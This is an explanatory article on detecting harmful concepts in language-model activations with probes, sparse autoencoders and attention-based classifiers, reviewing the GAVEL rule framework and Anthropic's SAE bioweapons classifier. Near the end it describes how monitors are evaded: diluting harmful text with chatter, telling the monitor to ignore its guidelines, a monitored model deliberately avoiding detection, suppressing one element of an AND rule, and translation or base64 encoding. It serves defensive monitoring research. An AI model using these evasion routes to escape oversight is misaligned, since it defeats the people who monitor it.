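# Sparse autoencoder features and transformer-based classifiers as concept detectors for monitoring language models

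## How a concept is detected in a model's activations

Companies that run large language models want to know when a conversation turns to something dangerous, such as a threat or a request for help with a cyberattack. A monitor is software that checks for this by scoring each message for some concept and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some monitors take the words of the conversation as input. Others take the language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing those words. A concept detector is any function that takes activations and returns a score for the presence of a named concept.

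The usual concept detector is a probe, a small classifier that a developer trains on examples written for one concept. Probes take very little compute to run, but every concept needs its own examples, and someone has to guess in advance which concepts will matter. Two other tools might do better. A sparse autoencoder sorts activations into a large dictionary of candidate concepts without labels. A classifier built on attention can learn which parts of a message to weigh. Attention is the mechanism by which transformers, the networks behind today's language models, combine information across a text. *GAVEL* (2026), a framework that combines detectors for small concepts by logical rules, suggests both tools as detection methods for future work.

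### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes how each layer takes in the sum of everything the earlier layers produced, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and the layers between them transform each token's vector separately. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that point.

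Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at a late token can carry information about the whole text before it. For example, the activation at the word "it" may depend on whether "it" refers to a cake or a bomb. A detector normally uses a single layer, which the developer picks by testing several. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried many layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and chose layer 31 of 80.

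One reason to monitor a model's activations as well as its text is that the text may mislead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. Another reason is that activations can separate harmful from harmless requests even where the model's behaviour does not. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested "abliterated" models, which are copies modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests in these copies almost exactly as well as in the originals.

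The best-supported reason to monitor a model's activations rather than its text is that it is cheaper. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Llorente-Saguer measured about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shares the model's computation and 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate text classifiers, though on different graphics cards. It is less clear whether activations also contain safety-relevant information that no reader of the text could get, and McKenzie and colleagues list this as an open question.

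### The linear probe

The simplest detector is a linear probe. For an activation x it computes

score = w · x + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each component of x, and b is a constant. The dot product w · x multiplies each component by its weight and adds up the results. If x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

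To train the probe, a developer collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, runs them through the language model, and saves the activations. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns each score into a probability; a score of 1.5 becomes about 0.82. The training loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the average loss stops falling. This procedure is ordinary logistic regression. Another method takes even less compute and sets w to the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference of means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class.

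The method needs little data, but what the probe detects depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are the names of other people, the probe may detect anything political, including the phrase "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, it may detect people in general. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in one standard dataset all end in a full stop and the harmless prompts in another mostly do not, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation mark would have scored almost perfectly. He stripped the punctuation before training. Most such regularities are harder to spot, and a probe will learn any of them that lowers the loss.

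### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without specifying which concepts it should find. It learns to reconstruct activations from a few directions in a large dictionary, and researchers hope that the directions useful for reconstruction will also be meaningful.

The motivation for sparse autoencoders comes from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and relying on few of them being present at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses this hypothesis to explain why individual neurons are poor units of analysis. For example, one neuron in the paper's small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper lists monitoring a network for a specific feature as one possible use of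 a good dictionary of features.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each feature i in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Apart from the ReLU, this is the formula of a linear probe, so an SAE's encoder amounts to a huge bank of probes that no one has labelled. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant vector d₀:

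x̂ = d₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, it is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty: it charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, and the constant λ sets the price.

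To illustrate the trade-off, suppose activations have only two components and the dictionary has three features, for threats, payments and weather. Their directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Let the encoder use the same three vectors, with all constants at zero. A message with a plain threat produces x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for threats and −1 for each of the other two features, which ReLU sets to zero. Although there are more features than components, the decoder returns an exact copy of x, 2d₁ = (2, 0), and the loss is just the penalty, 2λ.

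If a message threatens someone and demands a payment, with both concepts at strength 2, the activation is 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1 for threats, 1 for payments and −2 for weather. It identifies the right features, but at half their true strength, because the two directions partly cancel. The rebuilt activation is half as long as the original, and the squared error is 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when the threat feature exceeds 1.5 would catch the plain threat but miss this message.

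Real SAEs work in spaces with far more dimensions, so their feature directions can be closer to perpendicular and interfere less. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is available to a linear probe on raw activations but not to a detector that receives only feature strengths. A very large dictionary can also leave many features unused. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

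There are two quite different ways to make a detector out of this, and the debate over SAEs often runs them together. A developer can use one feature directly. Someone looks at the texts on which the feature is strongest, decides that it stands for threats, and sets an alarm on its strength. This needs no training examples, although checking the label does take examples, and the detector is only as good as the match between the feature and the concept. Or the developer can train an SAE probe, a classifier whose inputs are the strengths of many features:

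score = u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + … + b

The weights u come from labelled examples, as for a linear probe, so an SAE probe doesn't reduce the need for labels. It might still perform better than a linear probe on unfamiliar data, or have weights that a person can inspect, since each weight belongs to a feature with a description. In the toy case, an SAE probe with positive weights on both the threat and payment features could have flagged the extortion that the single threshold missed.

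### From tokens to a whole message

All of these detectors score each token, but a monitor needs one score for the whole message. The rule for reducing the token scores to one is called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's score, assuming that attention has carried the relevant information there. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens, and maximum pooling takes the highest.

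The choice of pooling method can greatly change a message's score. Suppose a message has 200 tokens, and four tokens near the start form a threat and score 10 each, while the rest score 0. Last-token pooling gives 0, mean pooling 0.2 and maximum pooling 10. Maximum pooling detects this threat most clearly, but it also lets a single misleading word produce a high score, and a long harmless document has thousands of chances to contain one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) averages scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that an isolated spike does not count as harm.

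An attention probe learns the pooling rule from data. It has two weight vectors, a query q, which decides how much each token counts, and a value vector v, which scores it. For a text with activations x₁ to xₙ,

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

The weights aⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the token scores. In the example, suppose q · x is 5 for the four threatening tokens and 0 for the others. The four tokens then receive about 75% of the total weight, and the message scores 7.5. If the same four tokens are in a document of 20,000 tokens, their share of the weight falls to about 3% and the score falls to 0.3. Larger attention probes use several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results.

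McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules for recognising high-stakes conversations, those in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. Attention pooling did best on their development data, but softmax pooling, which weights tokens by their own scores, was slightly ahead on the test sets, and plain averaging was not far behind. Last-token pooling did poorly throughout. The weights that attention pooling learns can also favour the wrong tokens. In one example, the word "jammer" received a high value score, but the query gave most of the weight to the harmless words "research" and "purposes", and the probe wrongly classed the message as low-stakes.

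Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that no ranking of pooling rules holds generally. He set each probe's threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would trigger it, and averaged the results over four small models. On raw prompts, last-token pooling caught 69% of the harmful ones and maximum pooling caught 81%. When he wrapped the prompts in the chat format that the models expect, last-token pooling caught 91%, probably because the last token then comes just before the model's answer. Pooling also changes the direction that the probe finds. On the same chat-formatted prompts at the same layer, maximum and last-token pooling both worked, but their directions were about 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean that they had nothing in common. A probe therefore finds one direction along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones under a particular setup, and there may be others.

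### Three kinds of transformer-based classifier

People use "transformer-based classifier" for at least three different things, which differ in what goes in and in what they cost.

The attention probe is the smallest classifier that applies attention layers to the monitored model's activations, and it adds very little computation. A developer can make it larger, for instance by passing each activation through a small neural network first, as Kramár and colleagues do.

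**Text classifiers** are separate language models that take the text of the conversation as input, not the monitored model's activations. McKenzie and colleagues built two versions. For the finetuned version, they replaced a model's output layer with a linear classifier and trained the whole model on labelled examples. For the prompted version, they left the model unchanged and asked it whether the conversation was high-stakes. Both versions require running a second language model for every check, so some monitors use a cascade, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and only uncertain ones go to the text classifier.

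Some language models detect concepts by answering questions about activations. The model receives the activations as part of its input, together with a question in plain words, such as whether the user is planning to hurt someone. In principle, one such model could detect any concept that a person can put into a question, without a new training set for each.

A claim that "transformers beat probes" may be based on any of these. If a text classifier with billions of parameters outperforms a linear probe, that is no evidence about whether attention over activations would also outperform it.

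### Accuracy, granularity and reliability

A replacement for hand-built probes has to do well on accuracy, granularity and reliability. Accuracy is how well the detector separates items with the concept from items without it. Granularity is how finely a set of detectors separates one concept from similar concepts. Reliability is whether performance holds up under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

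Two rates matter most for accuracy once a threshold is set. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, and no single threshold suits detectors whose scores are on different scales.

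That is a fair reason when the aim is to compare training recipes, but a monitor in use needs a threshold, and it works on traffic in which harm is rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.1%, there are about 1,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in twelve is real. Lowering the FPR by 0.9 percentage points therefore spares reviewers about 9,000 false alarms, but it may barely change the AUROC.

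Llorente-Saguer found this problem in ShieldGemma, a published text classifier with 9 billion parameters that he describes as deployed. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on his test prompts but caught only 30% of the harmful ones at an FPR of 1%. The AUROC can be high while this rate is low because the threshold for a 1% FPR depends entirely on the highest-scoring harmless prompts. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones.

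On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard more than 99%, while Llorente-Saguer's probes averaged 80%, so the result does not extend to text classifiers in general. The test set also contained only 750 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% is seven or eight prompts and an FPR of 0.1% is less than one. That is too small a set to determine whether a detector would be usable at the rates in the example above. McKenzie and colleagues nevertheless saw a similar gap on other data. Their probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier 55%.

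Granularity is harder to measure with a single number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of errors. A detector that catches nearly every instance of a concept but raises many false alarms may be tracking something broader, such as politics when the target is politicians. One that is almost always right when it fires but misses many instances may be tracking something narrower, such as French nouns when the target is French. Much published work does not test granularity because its detectors give only binary labels. For example, the probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) label content as harmful or not, which the paper describes as a limitation for deployments that need finer-grained risk scores.

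A probe can fail in ways that tests on familiar data don't reveal. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other people's datasets, where they mostly performed well. Handwritten prompts still caused errors. For example, a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit was classified as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Changing the monitored model can reduce performance more than changing the text. Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe on the base version of Gemma-3, a small open model from Google, and applied it to the version that Google had trained to follow instructions. Its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.98 for a probe fitted on the newer version. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 75%.

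## GAVEL: hand-built concept detectors combined by rules

A detector trained on a broad collection of harmful text tends to learn the broad topic, so one trained on hate speech may also flag a harmless conversation about ethnic cultures. Shir Rozenfeld and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham built *GAVEL* to avoid this. It splits a kind of misuse into smaller concepts, detects each one in the model's activations, and raises an alarm only when the detected concepts in combination satisfy a logical rule.

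The idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies share written rules for spotting intrusions and malicious files. A company could likewise share a rule for tax scams, which others could read, edit and apply to their own models. SAEs or transformers could replace the detectors for the small concepts without changing the rules.

### Training a detector for 23 concepts

Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 of these small concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Seven are directives to the user, such as to buy something, click a link or send money. Three are tasks the model carries out, such as building trust. Six are behaviours, including making threats and posing as a human, and seven are topics, including taxation, payment tools and personal information.

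For each element, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. The researchers first ran the texts through the monitored model unchanged, but the activations matched the intended concept only weakly. They got better results by putting each text into an instruction of the form "Think about making threats while revising the following" and saving the activations of the tokens that the model generated in reply. Asking for a revision without naming the concept worked less well. In real use, nobody tells the model to think about threats, but the detectors still worked on conversations without the instruction.

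For its input at each token, GAVEL takes the attention outputs from layers 13 to 26 of Mistral-7B, an open model, and joins them end to end into one vector with tens of thousands of components. Attention outputs gave an average TPR of 95.5% and an FPR of 1.0% on benign data, against 82.3% and 20.4% for activations from the layers that transform each token separately. More than half of the difference in TPR comes from one category, racist content, where the latter activations caught only 31% of cases. Those activations did slightly better than attention outputs on database attacks.

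GAVEL's detector is a small recurrent network with three layers of 256 gated recurrent units. It processes tokens in order and updates a memory vector at each step, with gates that control how much of the old memory it keeps. The network works on segments of five tokens, so information about text before a segment can reach it only through the monitored model's attention.

The network has 23 outputs, each the probability that one element is present. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so a token can count as both a threat and a mention of tax. The training labels are cruder, because each text counts as a positive example of one element and a negative example of the other 22. For example, "You will regret this unless you pay me" contains a demand for money, but if it is labeled as a threat, it trains the detector to treat the directive to send money as absent. The researchers chose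 this scheme because writing examples of every combination would be impractical.

The GAVEL paper argues that the detector can handle combinations of elements anyway. In 54% of the misuse conversations that GAVEL detected, the detector marked several elements as active on some tokens. This shows that it can report several elements at once, but not that those reports were right.

### Rules over a conversation

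An element counts as present once its probability passes a threshold at any token in a window. In most of the experiments the window was the whole conversation, so this is maximum pooling, carried out separately for each element. A rule is then a formula that joins elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for e-commerce scams is:

personal information AND payment tools AND (buy OR click OR download OR go somewhere OR grant OR provide OR send)

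Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to pose as an online shop's support desk. The bot asks a customer for a date of birth to confirm an order, which activates "personal information" and "provide". Several turns later, it claims that a refund has failed and that the customer must buy a gift card to release the money. "Payment tools" activates at the words "gift card", and since the other two conditions already hold, the rule fires. A company can make the rule stop the model, replace the answer with fixed text or steer the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules detect misuse. They also display the tokens that activated each element, so a reviewer can check why an alarm went off.

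This rule does not include deception as a condition, so a real support desk that asks for a postal address and a card number to pay out a refund meets all three conditions. The rule would suit a company whose assistant should never collect payment details, but it would be useless to a shop. The rule for election propaganda is even broader. It requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it would cover a neutral explainer about how to register to vote.

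Some of GAVEL's other rules include a sign of bad intent. The tax scam rule requires a threat as well as the topic of taxation, and the romance scam rule requires emotional engagement, a directive or payment, and either trust-building or pretending to be human. A company could add a similar condition to the e-commerce rule if it had a detector for it.

It would be hard to leave the distinction between a scam and a refund to the detector. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited activation probes and text classifiers used as safety guards. It gave these detectors written rules and found that their scores tracked how risky a text was in general rather than whether it broke the given rule. GAVEL doesn't require its detector to interpret a written rule, but a person has to express the distinction in terms of elements.

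### How errors combine

Suppose a rule requires three elements, and each detector catches its element in 95% of the conversations that contain it. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all three is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

so the rule misses about one case in seven, even though each detector misses only one in twenty. With five required elements the figure falls to 77%. For a three-element rule to catch 95% of cases, each detector would have to catch more than 98%.

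In exchange, the rule raises far fewer false alarms. If each of the three elements is wrongly detected in 5% of harmless conversations, and these errors are independent, all three will be wrongly detected in about one conversation in 8,000 (0.05³). Alternatives joined by OR have the opposite effect. If each of the seven directives has a 5% chance of false detection, again independently, at least one will be wrongly detected in 30% of harmless conversations. The e-commerce rule would then fire wrongly on only about one harmless conversation in 1,300.

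Closely related harmless text breaks the assumption of independence. In a real refund conversation, personal information, payment details and instructions occur together because the task needs all of them. The rule would raise a false alarm even if the detectors were correct about each element, so more accurate detectors wouldn't help. Detection errors are also likely to coincide, since one network computes all 23 probabilities from the same activations.

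Dependence between detection errors matters much more for false alarms than for missed cases. If each of three elements has a 95% chance of detection, the chance of detecting all three is between 85% and 95%. If the errors are independent, it is 86%, close to the worst case. If each element has a 5% chance of a false detection, the chance of falsely detecting all three in a harmless conversation is between zero and 5%, and the upper end is 400 times the figure under independence. A test on unrelated harmless text could easily make a rule look much more precise than it would be on conversations that resemble the misuse.

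GAVEL can also give a rule a continuous score, which a company can use to adjust its sensitivity. For elements joined by AND, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities (with three elements, the cube root of the product). Rozenfeld and colleagues chose this mean so that a missing element would pull the score down sharply. Three probabilities of 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score is still 0.43, so a threshold has to be fairly high to behave like a strict AND.

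### Tests on Mistral-7B

The main experiment covers nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, database attacks, racist content and three types of scam. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges for each kind, and GPT-5 checked them. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 50 of the 150 to help set thresholds and kept the rest for testing. They also had 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects for each kind of misuse. For racism, these included questions about the history and culture of particular ethnic groups.

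GAVEL's AUROC averaged 0.99 over the nine categories. The most informative comparison is with a classifier that also received attention outputs but learned each category of misuse as a whole, from 1,000 conversations per category. It averaged 0.97. The researchers attribute GAVEL's higher score to its finer concepts. At the thresholds they chose, the two systems compare as follows.

| Category | TPR, whole-category classifier | TPR, GAVEL | FPR, whole-category classifier | FPR, GAVEL |
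|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Database attacks (SQL injection) | 99% | 89% | 3% | 0% |
| Delusional thinking | 95% | 90% | 7% | 0% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | 62% | 99% | 12% | 2% |
| Racist content | 93% | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| Tax scams | 100% | 86% | 1% | 2% |
| Romance scams | 97% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

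The advantage in AUROC comes entirely from phishing and election propaganda. Both systems average 0.99 on the other seven categories. Requiring several concepts together also made GAVEL miss some tax scam conversations. It caught 86% of them, while the whole-category classifier caught them all.

It is also unclear how much of GAVEL's advantage comes from its finer concepts. The whole-category classifier was trained on activations recorded while the model processed finished conversations, without the instruction to think about a concept, and that instruction had improved GAVEL's own detectors. A fairer comparison would collect activations the same way for both.

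The comparison with commercial moderation tools is less informative than it looks, because it seems to use AUROCs computed from yes-or-no verdicts, and graded scores might have given higher ones. For instance, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 73% of phishing conversations with no false alarms, and its AUROC is listed as 0.86. That is roughly the average of the 73% of phishing conversations it flagged and the 100% of harmless ones it left unflagged, which is how AUROC works out for yes-or-no verdicts.

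GAVEL's false positive rate on harmless conversations varies between experiments. In the main results, it is zero for both racist content and e-commerce scams. In the experiment that compared attention outputs with other activations, what appears to be the same configuration had rates of 9% for racist content and 14% for e-commerce scams. A third set of results gives 2% and 4%. Different thresholds or training runs might explain the variation, but Rozenfeld and colleagues do not discuss it. Conversations at a real support desk would also satisfy the e-commerce rule, so its higher figures are not surprising.

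The researchers also ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections. The FPR was 0.8% on DialogueSum, a set of everyday dialogues for summarisation research, but 8.8% on UltraChat, a set of instructional conversations for training chat assistants. UltraChat is closer to what a deployed assistant would handle. At UltraChat's FPR and GAVEL's average TPR of 94%, fewer than one alarm in 900 would be real if harm were as rare as in the earlier example (100 cases in a million).

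It seems odd that GAVEL raised more false alarms on general conversations than on harmless ones chosen to resemble misuse. This may be because a general conversation can trigger any of the nine rules, while the related conversations mainly test the rule for their own category. Another possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts, the misuse conversations and the related harmless ones, so the thresholds may suit its style and transfer less well to other text. Mistral-7B also processed conversations written by another model, whereas in use GAVEL would monitor Mistral-7B as it wrote its own answers.

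Rozenfeld and colleagues have better evidence that the elements are more than English phrases. They trained the detectors on English and tested four categories in Spanish and Mandarin. In this experiment, the TPR was 90% to 98% in Spanish, 83% to 96% in Mandarin and 84% to 92% in English, and no FPR exceeded 2%. Activations in the middle-to-late layers apparently represent something like "making a threat" in much the same way across these languages, so one set of training texts may be enough for all three.

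A further experiment compares GAVEL with a text classifier, OpenAI's GPT-4 given a description of what to look for. On ordinary conversations, each caught about 94% of misuse on average. When the researchers mixed the harmful text with large amounts of harmless chatter, GPT-4's average fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. The researchers take this as a reason to monitor activations, but much of the result could be explained by how GAVEL pools detections across tokens. GAVEL records an element that appears at any token, so added text can't dilute it. A text classifier that judged the conversation in short pieces might also have kept catching the misuse.

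In another attack, the conversation told the monitor to ignore its guidelines. GPT-4's average fell to 56%, but GAVEL was unaffected because its small network can't follow instructions. Most detectors that take only activations would share this advantage over a prompted language model. In a third attack, the model knew it was being monitored and tried to avoid detection. GAVEL did better than GPT-4 on average but caught only 71% of tax scams, while GPT-4 caught 91%. None of these attacks specifically tried to keep an element inactive, which would be the obvious way to defeat an AND rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since a scam without a threat is a weaker scam, but they leave it to future work.

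### What a replacement would have to do

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend SAEs for future work but caution that they take substantial resources to train and are not guaranteed to find the particular concepts a policy needs.

Having to train an SAE is the weaker objection, because a developer does it only once per model and can use a published SAE where one exists. A more serious problem is that an SAE isn't guaranteed to have a feature for every element. For example, one of GAVEL's 23 elements is malformed database code, such as a condition that is always true. An SAE might well have a feature for database queries but none for malformed ones. If a rule requires an element that has no feature, the rule can never fire. A feature that covers only part of an element would be harder to notice, because the rule would still work in some cases.

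Other researchers have combined SAE features with logical rules. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which came out several months before GAVEL, does this to block unsafe prompts. It identifies SAE features relevant to unsafe requests and turns each into a yes-or-no condition, which holds when the feature's strength exceeds a threshold specific to that feature. A rule consists of groups of conditions, and it blocks the prompt if every condition in at least one group holds. GAVEL's rules have the same form, but ConceptGuard's concepts come from what the SAE happened to learn, while a person defines GAVEL's concepts, starting from the misuse to be prevented.

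*GateWatch* (2026) also builds Boolean rules over SAE features. It argues that a short logical formula is easier to check than an ordinary SAE probe, whose alarms are hard to explain briefly when many features contribute to the score. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses SAE features to monitor text as the model generates it, without token-level labels, and *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses SAEs to monitor the topic of a conversation. These systems make it plausible that SAE features could serve as cognitive elements. Testing whether they would work better than GAVEL's detectors would require comparing the two on the same rules and conversations.

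A replacement for GAVEL's detectors would need to detect several concepts at the same token. SAE features can do this because many are active at once. An attention probe that produces one score for a whole message would be enough for a rule that covers the entire conversation, but it couldn't show at which token the rule should stop the model. A transformer would have to produce a separate output for each concept at each token. It could also attend to much longer stretches of text than GAVEL's five-token segments.

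Low false positive rates are probably the hardest requirement, because an element counts as present if it appears at any token. A detector that is wrong on one harmless token in 10,000 will, if its errors are independent, report the element in 18% of harmless 2,000-token conversations. Joining elements with AND in a rule reduces false alarms, but it helps least on harmless conversations about topics related to the misuse, where several elements are likely to appear together. Any comparison should therefore include both ordinary assistant traffic and harmless conversations that could trigger a rule.

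*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) audits whether SAE features that correlate with a concept also have the expected causal role. In one realistic setup, 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation were possible noise. The paper recommends against basing any automated action directly on a feature's raw strength or its absence. It would allow a feature to send a conversation to closer review only after a separate test of that feature, repeated whenever someone retrains the SAE. A GAVEL rule that stops the model in mid-sentence would go against this advice if its elements were untested SAE features.

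The detector also has to be fast, because it runs at every token. On a workstation graphics card, Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds and used about 150 megabytes of memory. A full SAE could need far more memory and computation. With activations of 4,000 components, the encoder for one million features has 4 billion weights, more than half as many as Mistral-7B. However, the ReLU encoder described earlier lets a monitor compute only the features that appear in its rules, and 23 features would require 23 dot products per token. GAVEL's detector takes its input from 14 layers, though, and an SAE normally covers one, so a replacement might have to lose some information or combine several SAEs. For a transformer classifier, the added delay depends on its size and on how much earlier text it attends to at each step.

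Companies will also want to add concepts as new kinds of misuse appear. Changing a rule in GAVEL requires no training if the elements already exist. Adding an element requires generating a few hundred texts, retraining the small network and setting a threshold. The texts can be reused across monitored models, but the other steps have to be repeated for each one. Rozenfeld and colleagues built a tool in which language models write the elements, rules and training texts from a description of the misuse. On samples from three public datasets, these rules caught between 76% and 98% of harmful cases, but the results don't include false positive rates, so they don't show whether the rules were precise.

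Hand-built detectors are therefore already fairly easy to extend. Using an SAE would be quicker if it had a suitable feature, since a developer would only have to find the feature, check it and set a threshold. Otherwise, the developer would have to train an SAE probe, which would need much the same labelled data as a hand-built detector.

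## Anthropic's bioweapons classifier built on SAE features

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic built an SAE probe and compared it with a linear probe on raw activations at separating harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they ask readers to treat the results like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The results are still a good place to start, because other researchers later ran similar comparisons on other models, and some of the findings didn't carry over.

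The team already had other ways to prevent harmful answers, such as finetuning the model. A classifier might fail on different prompts than finetuning does. If so, a company could prevent more harmful answers by using both.

### The two classifiers

Bricken and colleagues took activations from the middle layers of two language models, an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they used an SAE with 1 million features. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set of human-written prompts.

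Both classifiers are logistic regressions trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes them less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. The researchers used an L2 penalty, α Σ wᵢ², for raw activations and an L1 penalty, α Σ |wᵢ|, for features, where α sets the strength of the penalty. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to zero lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1α but the L2 penalty by only 0.01α. An L2 classifier therefore keeps nearly all the inputs that contribute little, at small weights, while an L1 classifier drops most of them, so a person has far fewer of the million features to inspect.

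The choice of penalty seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran a similar comparison at OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT-4o and saw no difference in performance when they varied the penalty.

### Maximum pooling of features

The researchers used either each feature's strength at the last token or its highest strength at any token. Unlike the maximum pooling described earlier, the second method takes the maximum of each input before the probe computes a score.

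Taking the maximum over tokens works better for features than for raw activations, as the toy dictionary with features for threats, payments and weather shows. Suppose a message has two tokens, one a threat with activation (2, 0) and the other about the weather with activation (−1, −1.73). The maximum of each feature is 2 for threats, 0 for payments and 2 for weather, which shows that both topics appeared. The maximum of each raw component is (2, 0), the same as for a message containing only the threat. A raw component mixes several concepts and can be negative, so its maximum doesn't show whether any one concept appeared.

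With maximum pooling, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the 18-layer model's synthetic sets, and did best on the synthetic sets for Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues credit the pooling rule for this advantage. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that maximum pooling was crucial for SAE features but made probes on raw activations worse. Their pooled SAE probes did better than probes on the last token's raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. They did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews when training examples were scarce, probably because the last token held most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

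It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage comes from the SAE and how much from using every token. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, and later work found that attention probes on raw activations have the same advantage.

### Translated prompts and human-written prompts

The feature classifier's largest reported advantage was on a synthetic test set that the researchers had translated into other languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Its AUROC on this set was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. The gap was smaller on the untranslated prompts. In one example, the raw-activation classifier misclassified a harmless medical question after someone rewrote it in texting shorthand, while the feature classifier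 still classified it correctly.

On different data, Tillman and Mossing found that pooled SAE probes trained on English passages transferred worse to non-English ones than plain last-token probes did. Experts had labelled the passages by hand for OpenAI's moderation categories. This finding conflicts with the result above, which looks like good evidence that features generalise better.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Anthropic's test set reused the same prompts and changed only their language or encoding. OpenAI's non-English passages were different texts, and probably differed from the English ones in subject and style too. Anthropic had also trained its SAE on a large amount of biology text, while OpenAI's SAE had no extra training data on harassment or violence.

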